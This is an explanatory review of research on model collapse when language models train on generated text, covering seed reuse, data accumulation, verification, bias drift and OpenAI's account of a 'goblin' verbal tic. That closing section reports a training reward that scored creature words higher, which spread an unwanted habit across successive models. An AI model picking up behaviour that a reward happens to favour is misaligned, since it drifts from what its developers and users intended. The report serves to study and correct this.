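When a researcher sends vLLM a batch of prompts with a single seed, every prompt gets the same random draws at the same position in the text. Suppose a word has a probability of 10% and a favorable draw of 0.05. vLLM then picks it about 64% of the time, even across unrelated prompts. Training on those answers raises the word's probability. If the next round uses the same seed, the word gets the same draw, and at a probability of 30% it would be picked about 89% of the time. Repeating this can let a few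 words dominate the generated text.

When all the prompts in a batch share one random seed, each answer still looks like a proper random sample on its own, at least before any training, and the problem is visible only when answers are compared. In five of the untrained models, 6% to 9% of answers shared their first three words with another answer when the batch had one seed, compared with at most 0.3% when each prompt had its own seed.

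Liu and Han tested eight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation a model continued 4,200 short openings from Wikipedia text, a filter kept 2,100 of the results, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on those. The main measure was the share of four-word sequences that were unique, which started at 0.98 or above. With two of the models, they separated the effect of sharing a seed across the batch from the effect of reusing it in every generation:

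| Shared across the batch | Reused every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B, generation 3 | StableLM-3B, generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| No | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fast loss happens only when both conditions hold. When they did, seven of the eight models fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 by generation 3, and in four of the runs a single phrase appeared in at least 99% of the answers. With independent seeds, all seven stayed at 0.98 or higher.

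Using a new shared seed in every generation mostly prevents the loss of rare events, but a phrase can still spread by chance. In one such run, "British Army Chief General" appeared in 15% of the answers by generation 8.

The damage also outlasts the setting that caused it. Liu and Han gave each prompt its own seed when sampling from the third-generation StableLM-2-1.6B model, which had put the same phrase in every answer. The share of unique sequences recovered to 0.82, but the phrase still appeared in 46% of the answers because the model had learned it in training.

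Even with independent seeds, five of the eight models drifted slowly, as the theory of gradual error predicts, and the other three became incoherent within three generations. One of those three, Granite-3.3-2B, ended up producing loops of brackets and punctuation. Its answers all differed from one another, so it still scored close to 1 for unique sequences, and measuring only diversity would have missed the failure.

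The evidence has gaps. Most conditions were run only once, and the effect disappeared in the two models that Liu and Han tested at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model choose its more probable words more often. Replayed seeds probably don't explain the *Nature* result, because it used beam search, which normally involves no random draws.

Duplicate texts caused by shared random seeds may have affected other published work. Liu and Han examined the code and data of *Collapse or Thrive* (2025), by Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, and found that its script used one seed for 64 identical prompts at a time. In one released dataset, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han don't claim that this changed the study's conclusions. They fix the problem by giving every prompt its own seed, which takes one line of code.

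## When real data or checking prevents the loss

In most of the loops described so far, each model trained mainly or entirely on its predecessor's text. Developers can instead keep the original human text, add fresh human text, or check what a model writes before training on it. Researchers disagree about how much these measures help. Some have proved that a loop can run forever without its error passing a fixed limit, while others have concluded that collapse can occur even when only 1% of the training data is generated. Each result holds under its own assumptions, and the two groups define collapse differently.

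### Replacing old data or adding to it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* compared the two regimes by training small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. Each trained model wrote a new dataset as large as the original, which has 470 million tokens. The team then trained a fresh model on either the new stories alone or the old and new data together.

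When new data replaced the old, the models' loss on held-out original stories (the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better) kept rising over the generations. A sample from the eighth generation contained non-words such as "Mamaing". When the data accumulated instead, the loss stayed level or fell. This was true for every model size and both sampling temperatures the team tried.

Accumulation also gives later models more text to train on, which could have explained the difference. To check, the team trained each generation only on newly generated text, but used as much of it as the accumulated dataset would have contained. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so more text alone doesn't prevent the decline.

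GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment were also generated by models. The experiment therefore tests whether a loop preserves its starting data, whatever their source. It provides little evidence about whether rare human knowledge survives, because stories for small children contain few unusual facts.

In the theory of *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model collapses if any of its training data traces back, directly or through other models, to a model with no stable source. A model that never retrains counts as stable. A model can therefore train entirely on generated text without collapsing, but one unstable model can cause those that learn from it to collapse.

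### The arithmetic of accumulation

Linear regression shows why the two regimes differ. Suppose an answer depends on *d* inputs plus random noise with variance σ². The first model learns from *T* real examples. It then produces *T* new answers, again with noise, and the next model learns from those. The first model's expected squared error is

$$E = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T - d - 1}$$

For the *n*th model in the chain, the error becomes

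$$\text{replace: } E \times n \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } E \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) \le E \times \frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

Under replacement, each model keeps all of its predecessor's error and adds a fixed amount of new error. Under accumulation, the *n*th batch makes up only 1/*n* of the data, so its noise moves the model 1/*n* as far and adds 1/*n*² as much squared error. These additions shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite.

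If the generated dataset grows but the developer keeps no real data, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. This sum grows slowly, like the logarithm of *n*, but without limit.

With *d* = 10, *T* = 100 and σ = 1, *E* is 10/89, or about 0.112. The errors are then:

| Model in the chain | Replace | Growing generated data, no real data | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 10th | 1.124 | 0.329 | 0.174 |
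| 100th | 11.236 | 0.583 | 0.184 |
| Limit | None | None | 0.185 |

By the 100th model, only 1% of the accumulated data are real, yet the error has barely changed since the 10th. Training only on the 100 real examples would still be better than accumulation, keeping the error at 0.112, because in this setting the generated answers add no information about the truth beyond what the real ones contain.

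*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extended the limit beyond linear regression. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) studied models fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable. Under standard smoothness conditions, the error stays within a bound that doesn't depend on the number of generations, even as the share of real data falls towards zero. Each batch has to be large enough, but the required size grows very slowly with the number of generations.

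Barzilai and Shamir also constructed models that break these conditions. In one case, the first model is excellent but the second has a fixed chance of being badly wrong, even though all the original data are still in the training set. Accumulating data therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that later models stay accurate. Barzilai and Shamir argue that neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately, but they don't prove this for any large language model.

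### How 1% of generated data can matter

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much harsher conclusion, also from linear regression. They mixed real examples with a share *p* of generated ones and found that, with *n* examples in total, the error is approximately

$$\text{error} \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2 c^2$$

Here *c*² measures the average gap between the generated and true answers, before noise. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so past a certain point, enlarging the dataset while keeping the same share of generated data no longer helps. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse.

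With *d* = 10 and σ = 1 again, and 1% generated data of very low quality (*c*² = 1), the second term is 0.0001. With 1,000 examples the first term is 0.01, a hundred times as large, so the generated data hardly matter. The two terms are equal at 100,000 examples. With a million examples, the error is 0.00011, while a million real examples would bring it down to 0.00001. The generated data make the error 11 times as large, but it is still tiny, so a model can collapse in this sense and still be very good.

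The result also depends on *c*² staying fixed. Dohmatob and colleagues count any data as synthetic if its distribution differs from the test distribution, so unrepresentative human text would have the same effect. In the accumulating loop, however, generated answers come from a model that learned from the real data, and their errors shrink as the batches get larger.

In a test with language, the team trained GPT-2 models on BabiStories, a remake of TinyStories generated by the open model Mixtral. Even moderate shares of generated stories slowed the improvement from extra training text, and the team expects that improvement to plateau eventually. Using larger models didn't reliably prevent the slowdown. When the team trained only on generated stories, deeper models did better with fewer than 10 billion tokens but worse with more than 30 billion.

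One possible remedy is to give generated examples less weight. Dohmatob and colleagues found that in the linear model, the best weight approaches zero as the dataset grows, which amounts to discarding the generated examples.

### The cost of not knowing which text is real

Web text isn't reliably labeled as real or generated, so a developer usually can't discard the generated part. In *Model non-collapse*, Kanabar and Gastpar (2025) calculated how much less accurate estimates become without those labels. Their task was simply to estimate how often each of several outcomes occurs, with new real and generated samples arriving together in every round.

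Suppose a share *h* of *n* samples is real. A developer has *nh* useful samples if labels show which ones are real, but without labels the whole set is only about as informative as *nh*² real samples. When the true frequency of an outcome changes by one percentage point, its frequency in the mix changes by only *h* percentage points, while the random error stays about the same. Recovering the true frequency means dividing by *h*, which multiplies the random error by 1/*h*. Offsetting that increase takes 1/*h*² times as many samples.

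A million samples, a tenth of them real, are worth about 100,000 real samples if labels show which ones are real, and about 10,000 if there are no labels. The loss is much smaller at the level of machine-written text that Visokay and colleagues estimated for the web in August 2026. With 76% human pages, a million pages would be worth about 760,000 human pages with labels and 580,000 without.

In Kanabar and Gastpar's analysis, the penalty stays within a constant factor as long as the real share of new data stays above some fixed level. If that share keeps falling towards zero, the estimates still converge on the truth, but the penalty can grow without limit, which means the model can learn ever more slowly than it could have. Their estimator also uses the share of real samples, which no developer knows for the web, so the penalty in practice could be higher.

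### How the definition settles the dispute

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term, some of which conflict. Under the strictest definition, any increase in error compared with training on real data counts as collapse, even if the error soon stops growing.

In their example, two teams interpreted the same graph in opposite ways. An image generator's error doubled by the fifth round of training and then leveled off. The researchers who ran the experiment described this as collapse because the error had risen. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* cited it as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

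The results for accumulating data line up once the senses are separate:

| Sense of collapse | Does it happen when data accumulate? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Error grows without limit | No, if the model meets certain conditions | *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*; Barzilai and Shamir |
| Extra data help less than they should | Yes, if the real share of new data keeps falling or the generated data have a fixed error | Kanabar and Gastpar; Dohmatob and colleagues |
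| Rare cases or variety disappear | Probably to some extent, at an unknown rate | Schaeffer and colleagues |

Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or endlessly growing error in future models, because developers add to their old data, but they do expect models to lose some rare material. They knew of no work connecting the loss of variety to how data accumulate, so the protection in the first row of the table may not extend to the third. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, an image model trained on accumulating data still drew both men and women but seemed to stop drawing glasses.

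Average loss is a poor measure of whether a model has forgotten rare material. If one token in a million concerns a rare fact, and the model's loss on that token rises from 5 to 15, the average rises by only 0.00001. The TinyStories experiment measured average loss, so its results don't rule out that models forgot some rare material even when data accumulated.

### What one outside data point can do

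Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) found in *Lost in Retraining* that a single outside data point in each generation can prevent collapse in exponential families, a class of fairly simple probability models that includes coin tosses and the Poisson distribution. *Physical Review Letters* published the final version of the paper in May 2026.

In each generation, the model produces *M* samples, the researchers add *m* points from an outside source, and they fit the next model to all of them. With no outside points, the model's averages drift at random until they get stuck, as the tap water answer did when its frequency reached zero. An outside point pulls the model back towards its source. As *M* grows, this pull weakens because the point is a smaller share of the data, but the random drift weakens at the same rate. A single outside point in each generation can therefore prevent collapse no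 matter how much generated data surrounds it.

The model's parameters θ then keep moving forever, and over the long run they follow the distribution

$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-2m\,D_{KL}(q \,\|\, \theta)}$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how badly the model describes the outside source *q*. The formula shows how little one point achieves. Take a fair coin, with one real toss per generation. In the long run, every estimate of the chance of heads between 0% and 100% is equally likely. The model never gets permanently stuck on heads, but it has forgotten that the coin is fair. With 100 real tosses per generation, the estimate stays within about 7 percentage points of 50% for 95% of the time.

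Rare answers get even less protection. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 answers in each generation and the developer adds one human answer, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning tap water. Tap water can return after it disappears, but it would be missing from about 98% of generations.

Jangjoo and colleagues found that a prior, meaning an initial belief about which parameters are likely, can also prevent collapse, but without outside data the model settles around the prior rather than the truth. In their Poisson example, the model collapses to zero even with a prior unless it receives outside data.

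The King's College London press release *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) states that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases". The paper concludes more cautiously that the effect depends on the model, the prior and the source of the outside data, and it notes that large neural networks work in a very different regime. The researchers saw similar behavior in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, but had yet to test larger ones.

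The theory also assumes that each model samples fairly from what it has learned, but beam search and low temperatures skew the samples. One data point among millions can't offset that distortion. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) similarly found that biased fitting speeds up collapse, so sample sizes must grow even faster to prevent it.

*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) accounts for both temperature and training error. Its guarantee requires a minimum ratio of human to generated data, which rises with the number of possible outcomes. In one illustration, the ratio grows slightly faster than the number of outcomes to the power of 2.5, so 1,000 outcomes would require more than 30 million human examples for each generated one. No developer could meet this condition, but it is only sufficient, so a much smaller share of human data may work.

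### Checking answers adds information

Developers can also filter out bad output before training. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can work, using a small model trained to calculate eigenvalues, which are numbers that characterize a matrix. The model's single best guess was within 1% of the correct values 20% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate for 60% of the matrices, but the model couldn't identify which one. A verifier that can distinguish good answers from bad ones adds information that the model lacks.

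The verifier doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the verifier keeps a correct answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, Feng and colleagues proved that training succeeds if the generator's error rate is below

$$p_* = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

The threshold is the generator's error rate at which the verifier keeps equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If the verifier keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the threshold is 75%. If the generator is wrong 60 times in 100, the verifier would keep 36 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, so the next model would train mostly on correct answers. Without a verifier, the threshold is 50%.

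The eigenvalue experiments were broadly consistent with this. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times as many examples as the original model was trained on, still did worse than the original. Keeping only accurate answers nearly doubled the accuracy.

The team also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 to summarize news articles. The model learned from one-eighth of the available human summaries and then summarized all the articles. The team kept the one-eighth of its summaries that best matched the human ones, and a model trained on those beat one trained on the full set of human summaries. This didn't save human work, though, because the selection required a human summary of every article.

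Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but using it to choose which of Llama 2's summaries to train on worked about as well as choosing at random. Training on the summaries that Llama 2 itself found most predictable worked better. Feng and colleagues attribute part of this gain to the new articles, which supplied outside information, and suggest that the selected examples were easier to learn from.

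A verifier can itself be biased. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyzed this case in linear regression and found that whether filtering improves the next model depends on the verifier's bias, its strictness and the amount of generated data it filters.

### Choosing what people prefer changes the target

Choosing answers because people like them works differently, even though it also discards part of the output. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a loop in which a model produces several candidates and a user picks one. The chance of picking a candidate rises with its reward *r*, in the same way as in the reward model described earlier. If the next model trains only on the picks, and the user chooses from a very large number of candidates each time, the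 probability of an answer *x* becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) \times \frac{e^{r(x)}}{\text{average of } e^{r} \text{ under } p_t}$$

Answers with above-average values of $e^r$ become more common and the rest become rarer. After *t* rounds, an answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by $e^{t\,r(x)}$ and rescaled. RLHF has the same solution when the strength of its penalty for moving away from the original model is 1/*t*. Each round of selection is therefore like weakening that penalty, even though no reinforcement learning takes place.

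Suppose the sourdough chatbot gives its quick list half the time and asks about the water the other half, and users' reward for the list is 0.5 higher than for the question. Each round multiplies the odds of the list by about 1.65, so after ten rounds the chatbot gives the list 99% of the time. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop converges on the answers with the highest reward and loses all others. This can be useful if the reward reflects accuracy, but the loop will optimize charm if that is what users reward.

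Real data limit this drift but don't remove it. If half of the training data in every round come from the original mix of answers, the list settles at about 61%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that in this case the model stays within a bounded distance of the original distribution, while its average reward still ends higher than it started.

This protection has limits. In image experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model from people who maliciously selected examples. Users' tastes can also change in response to the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies this feedback in theory and in tests with GPT-2 on news text. It identifies drifting preferences and lost diversity as the main risks.

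### Generated text in deliberate pretraining

The best evidence on deliberately training models on generated text comes from *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which tested rephrased text and textbook-style passages that a model wrote from scratch. Mixing rephrased text with natural text made the loss on held-out text fall significantly faster during training. Textbook-style text often made models worse, even in mixtures that were mostly natural text, and the harm was greatest when the training set was small.

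This difference fits the results on verification. A plausible explanation is that a rephrased page still contains facts from its original writer, while a passage written from scratch can contain only information already in the model that generated it. The comparison of losses doesn't establish this explanation.

The study also found that one round of training on generated text doesn't necessarily degrade a large model, though the 1% result might suggest otherwise. Developers have acted on this view. The Olmo 3 team, for example, used a lot of generated text in midtraining and found that some of it improved the model's maths.

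These gains all come from a single round. Xie and Hu describe a maximum safe share of generated data for loops that keep mixing it with real data. This limit varies by task, and a mixture that helped one model may not be safe for its successors.

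## What language models lose while their text still reads well

Average prediction error doesn't reliably show whether a model still gets facts right, writes working programs or treats men and women alike. Researchers have tracked all of these over repeated rounds of training on generated text. Their models are small, with at most 7 billion parameters. Some of the studies have no comparison run on human text, which makes it harder to tell which changes the generated text caused.

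### Facts

In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (2025), Keisha, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google chat model, on short Wikipedia passages for up to 15 generations. In separate runs, the previous generation's model produced a quarter, half or all of the training text. The team tested each generation on 100 questions from each of five subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark.

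The paper describes three stages. At first the model answers accurately. Then it gets more answers wrong, while still answering in the requested format and with high confidence. Finally its accuracy falls to roughly the level of guessing and its text becomes incoherent. The decline began sooner when a larger share of the training text was model-generated.

One question was about Spain's motives in the Americas. The model trained on one-quarter generated text at first gave the correct answer, expanding Spanish territory, a probability of 0.999. At generation 6 it answered that the Spanish were escaping oppression at home, and by generation 10 it gave that wrong answer a probability of 0.98. This example is weak evidence, because in the run with only generated text the wrong answer already appears at generation 0, when all three runs should have been using the same untouched model.

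The speed of the decline also depended on the prompt. When half the training text was generated, accuracy on US history fell to the level of guessing by generation 6 if the prompt included solved examples, by generation 7 if it gave only the question and lettered options, and by generation 8 if it asked for a short answer. A model that fails with one prompt but does better with another retains some of the facts, so part of the measured decline is a loss of the ability to follow a prompt.

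No run used only human text, so repeated training on Wikipedia passages could by itself have made the chat model worse at answering questions. But the decline was faster when the share of generated text was larger, which suggests that generated text was at least partly responsible. Some of its effect probably comes from the decoding method, because the team let the model choose only among its more probable tokens, which removes rare wordings much as beam search does.

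Training only on passages about religion seemed to protect the model's knowledge of religion. Its accuracy on that subject fell 15 times more slowly than with general Wikipedia text. Over 15 generations, it lost less than one question in 100, compared with about 13. The team tested this protection only on religion, so the model's other knowledge may have fared worse.

### Code that a model reviews itself

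*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) put four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters through a training loop. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those for 3,000 steps. The study then measured how often each model solved the short Python problems in the HumanEval+ and MBPP+ benchmarks.

Some runs had no filter. Others used a fixed outside check, such as whether the program compiles. In the rest, the model reviewed its own work. One version of this kept the quarter of programs for which the model most strongly preferred the label "good" to "bad". Every run ended well below its starting score, as these two models show:

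| Model and benchmark | Start | Round 5, no filter | Round 5, must compile | Round 5, model's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, HumanEval+ | 37% | 4% | 10% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, MBPP+ | 58% | 8% | 13% | 7% |
| StarCoder2-3B, HumanEval+ | 27% | 10% | 9% | 12% |
| StarCoder2-3B, MBPP+ | 49% | 17% | 7% | 7% |

Which filter scores best depends on the benchmark. Filtering by the model's own verdict gave the highest HumanEval+ score for three of the four models, but on MBPP+ it did worse than no filter for both models in the table. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so the difference between 10% and 12% for Qwen2.5-Coder is four problems. The results support the finding that all the runs got worse, but not a ranking of the filters.

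Song and colleagues also explain how self-review can stop working. If *p*(*c*) is the probability that the model writes program *c*, and *r*(*c*) is the probability that the filter accepts it, the accepted programs have the distribution

$$q(c) = \frac{p(c)\,r(c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c')\,r(c')}$$

If the filter has the same acceptance rate for everything the model tends to write, *r* cancels out and the filter changes nothing. A model that reviews its own code could drift toward this point, because training changes how it judges code as well as how it writes it. The evidence for this drift is modest. One filter scored programs by how predictable they were to SantaCoder, the smallest model. It accepted 17% of SantaCoder's own programs in the first round and 24% in the fifth.

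A compile check can't drift, but it tests very little. After ten rounds of a run with this check, the team sampled 500 programs and counted 89% as valid. The 89% includes programs that stopped because a library was missing, and only 11% ran without any error.

Much of the damage came early. Without a filter, SantaCoder's HumanEval+ score fell from 17% to 9% after one round and to 7% after five. None of the main comparisons included a model trained on human-written code for the same number of steps, so the study can't separate the effect of recursion from that of heavy training on a narrow set of programs. A filtered run that added 5% fresh, verified code in each round kept 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% for the same filter without fresh code and 36% with no filter. This conflicts with the usual finding that real data protects a model, though 5% may have been too little.

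### Gender bias in generated biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) separate the causes most clearly in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from each of 28 professions. Then, in each of five rounds, they trained the model on a replacement set it had generated.

To measure bias, they had the model choose a person's profession from two options and compared its accuracy on biographies of men and women. If $m_c$ and $w_c$ are the percentages of men and women in profession *c* whom the model labels correctly, the gap is

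$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c=1}^{28}(m_c - w_c)^2}$$

The team wrote the replacement biographies in two ways. In one, the model completed the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so that a little over half of the average text was generated. In the other, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three human examples. A control run kept training on the original human biographies. The first round of training, on human text, was the same for all three:

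| Rounds of training | Human text: gap | Human text: MMLU | Completed openings: gap | Completed openings: MMLU | Whole biographies: gap | Whole biographies: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 38.2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 12.4 | 36.3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 5 | 12.6 | 34.6 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
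| 6 | – | – | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

After five rounds, the model trained on completed openings scored almost the same on MMLU as the one trained on human text. Most of its decline in general knowledge therefore came from repeated training on short biographies, whether a person or a model wrote them. The gap between men and women widened only with generated text, so the generated text probably caused that change.

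Recursion explains less of the widening. When the team restarted from an earlier copy of the model in every round, so that only the text carried over, nearly all of the increase came in the first round. The gap with completed openings was 17.5 after one round of generated text and 17.9 after five.

With whole biographies, the gap widened and then shrank almost to where it began. By then the model scored no better than guessing on MMLU, and its accuracy at naming professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. A model that guesses makes the same mistakes about everyone, so the smaller gap is probably a sign of damage.

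The average also doesn't show how much the professions differ. In the last round with completed openings, the model identified male attorneys correctly 49 percentage points more often than female ones, up from 21 points at the start. The other option was always "paralegal", so the model must have labeled at least 49% of the female attorneys as paralegals. For nurses, where the other option was "physician", the gap in favor of women grew from 9 points to 43. These two professions account for about two thirds of the increase in the average squared gap, while the gap for interior designers shrank.

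Scores on two other bias tests in the same run moved in opposite directions. One test measures how differently the model rates stereotypes about men and women, and that score doubled. On a set of paired sentences, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the stereotyped sentence rose from 58% to 61% and then fell to 56%.

### What survives repeated copying

Linguists have studied a similar process in people. In iterated learning experiments, one person learns an artificial language and produces examples for the next person to learn from. Over many rounds, the language drifts toward forms that are easy to learn. It stays expressive only if people also have to use it to communicate.

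Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used this theory in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* to predict what language models would lose. They ran LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations of 50,000 passages each, with five random seeds. Every generation started from the original model, so only the text passed from one to the next. This rules out the effects of accumulated training, which complicate the code and biography experiments.

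Rare sentence patterns lost the most variety, as the theory of sampling error predicts. The rarest quarter kept 32% of its original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Irregular verbs became regular, starting with uncommon ones, and "wrung" had become "wringed" by generation 3. Patterns that depend on context disappeared after about four generations on average, and purely grammatical ones after about nine. A model in such a loop would lose "It was the water that ruined the loaf" well before it lost "The water ruined the loaf".

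Most distinctively, the theory predicts that a model that only copies should at first use similar structures for sentences with similar meanings more consistently, because regular patterns are easier to learn, and then less consistently, because nothing rewards clear communication. On a measure of this consistency where human text scores 0.43, LLaMA-2 rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation 3 and fell to 0.31 by generation 10. Keeping a random 70% of the passages made little difference, but keeping the 70% that a larger model could best summarize and answer questions about held the score at 0.48.

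The score may have risen early on only because the model made messy text more regular. A further experiment tested this by starting from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. The score still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, which is no bigger than the differences between random seeds at the end of the main experiment. The evidence for the later fall is much stronger than the evidence for the rise.

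Decoding settings changed the speed of these effects but not their direction. At a temperature of 0.5, the score peaked at generation 2 and ended at 0.24, while at a temperature of 1.0 it peaked at generation 4 and ended at 0.37.

One measure is hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues fitted a curve to how quickly word frequency falls from common words to rare ones, and its exponent dropped from 1.07 to 0.82. A lower exponent means that frequency falls more slowly, which by itself would suggest a more even use of words, but they read the drop as narrowing.

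### Models that train on one another

A model trained on web text is likely to train on the output of many other models as well as its own. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) simulated this with two copies of the same model. They fine-tuned one on science questions, the other on grade-school math, and both on a shared collection of books. In each later generation, the copies trained on their original data, on text generated by both copies, or on an equal mix of the two.

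The results below are for Llama 3.2 1B after 15 generations. Lower loss is better. Similarity measures how close the two models' answers are in meaning, with 1 being the closest possible match.

| Measure | Start | Original data only | Half generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model's loss on math | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Math model's loss on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
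| Math model's loss on math | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Similarity on science | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Similarity on math | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

With an equal mix, each model got better at the other's subject and barely changed on its own, but their answers also became more alike. Neither the improvement nor the added similarity appeared with the original data alone, so the exchange of generated text caused both. On the shared books, however, the models grew more similar even without generated text.

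A simple version of the study's linear theory shows why the benefit and the cost come together. Suppose each model estimates a single number, and their own data point to $a_1$ and $a_2$. In each generation, a model gives its own data a weight of 1 − α and the pooled output of both models a weight of α. The estimates settle at

$$\theta_1 = \left(1 - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\right)a_1 + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,a_2, \qquad \theta_1 - \theta_2 = (1-\alpha)(a_1 - a_2)$$

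With α = 0.5, a quarter of the first model's estimate comes from the second model's data, and the difference between the two models halves. The same change that lets the first model learn from the second also makes it more like the second. In this simple case, that change is complete after one round.

Vu and colleagues measured how well the science model predicted the text, not how many math problems it solved. Its lower loss may therefore mean that it learned what math answers look like rather than how to do math.

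### Which measures move first

The measures that stayed flat or improved in these experiments mostly compare a model with its own output. When StarCoder2 trained on its own unfiltered code, its training loss halved between the first and fifth rounds while its MBPP+ score fell from 30% to 17%. In the biography experiment with completed openings, perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6, but Proskurina and colleagues calculated it on the text the model had just trained on. Gemma's confidence in its answers also stayed high after the answers had become wrong.

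Tests with an outside answer key generally gave an earlier warning, but their scores didn't change in a consistent order. Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before general ability declines. This was true in the first round of completed openings, when the bias gap grew by 2.7 points and MMLU fell by only 0.2. But over the next two rounds, the gap hardly changed and MMLU fell by more than 6 points.

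Perplexity can still be useful if researchers calculate it on human text that the model hasn't seen. In the Gemma run with only generated text, perplexity on such text rose sharply, while perplexity on the model's own text held steady between generations 5 and 10. Comparing answers with a human reference can also mislead. Keisha and colleagues found that late in that run, an automatic score for agreement with the correct answers rose because the model's gibberish happened to share words with them.

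## How habits and hidden traits pass to later models

Generated text can pass on a model's style as well as its facts and mistakes. In the clearest case from a commercial product, OpenAI's GPT-5 models mentioned goblins more and more often from late 2025, in answers that had nothing to do with folklore. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward used in training.

### The goblin loop

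After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time OpenAI found that most of the goblin mentions came from one setting. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the one called Nerdy had a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) that asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere.

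The prompt explained some of this, but not why the habit had grown from one model to the next. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks from reinforcement learning, with and without the creature words. The reward that was supposed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI describes the result as a loop:

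1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word.
3. The word becomes more common in the model's rollouts.
4. Some of those rollouts go into supervised fine-tuning data.
5. The model that trains on them uses the word even more readily.

The reward applied only to answers under the Nerdy prompt, but creature words increased during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if goblins had appeared in 8% of Nerdy answers and 0.1% of the others, a doubling would have raised those rates to 16% and 0.2%. The second increase is small, but it applies to 39 times as many responses.

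OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions fell. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Further checks showed that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics too, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

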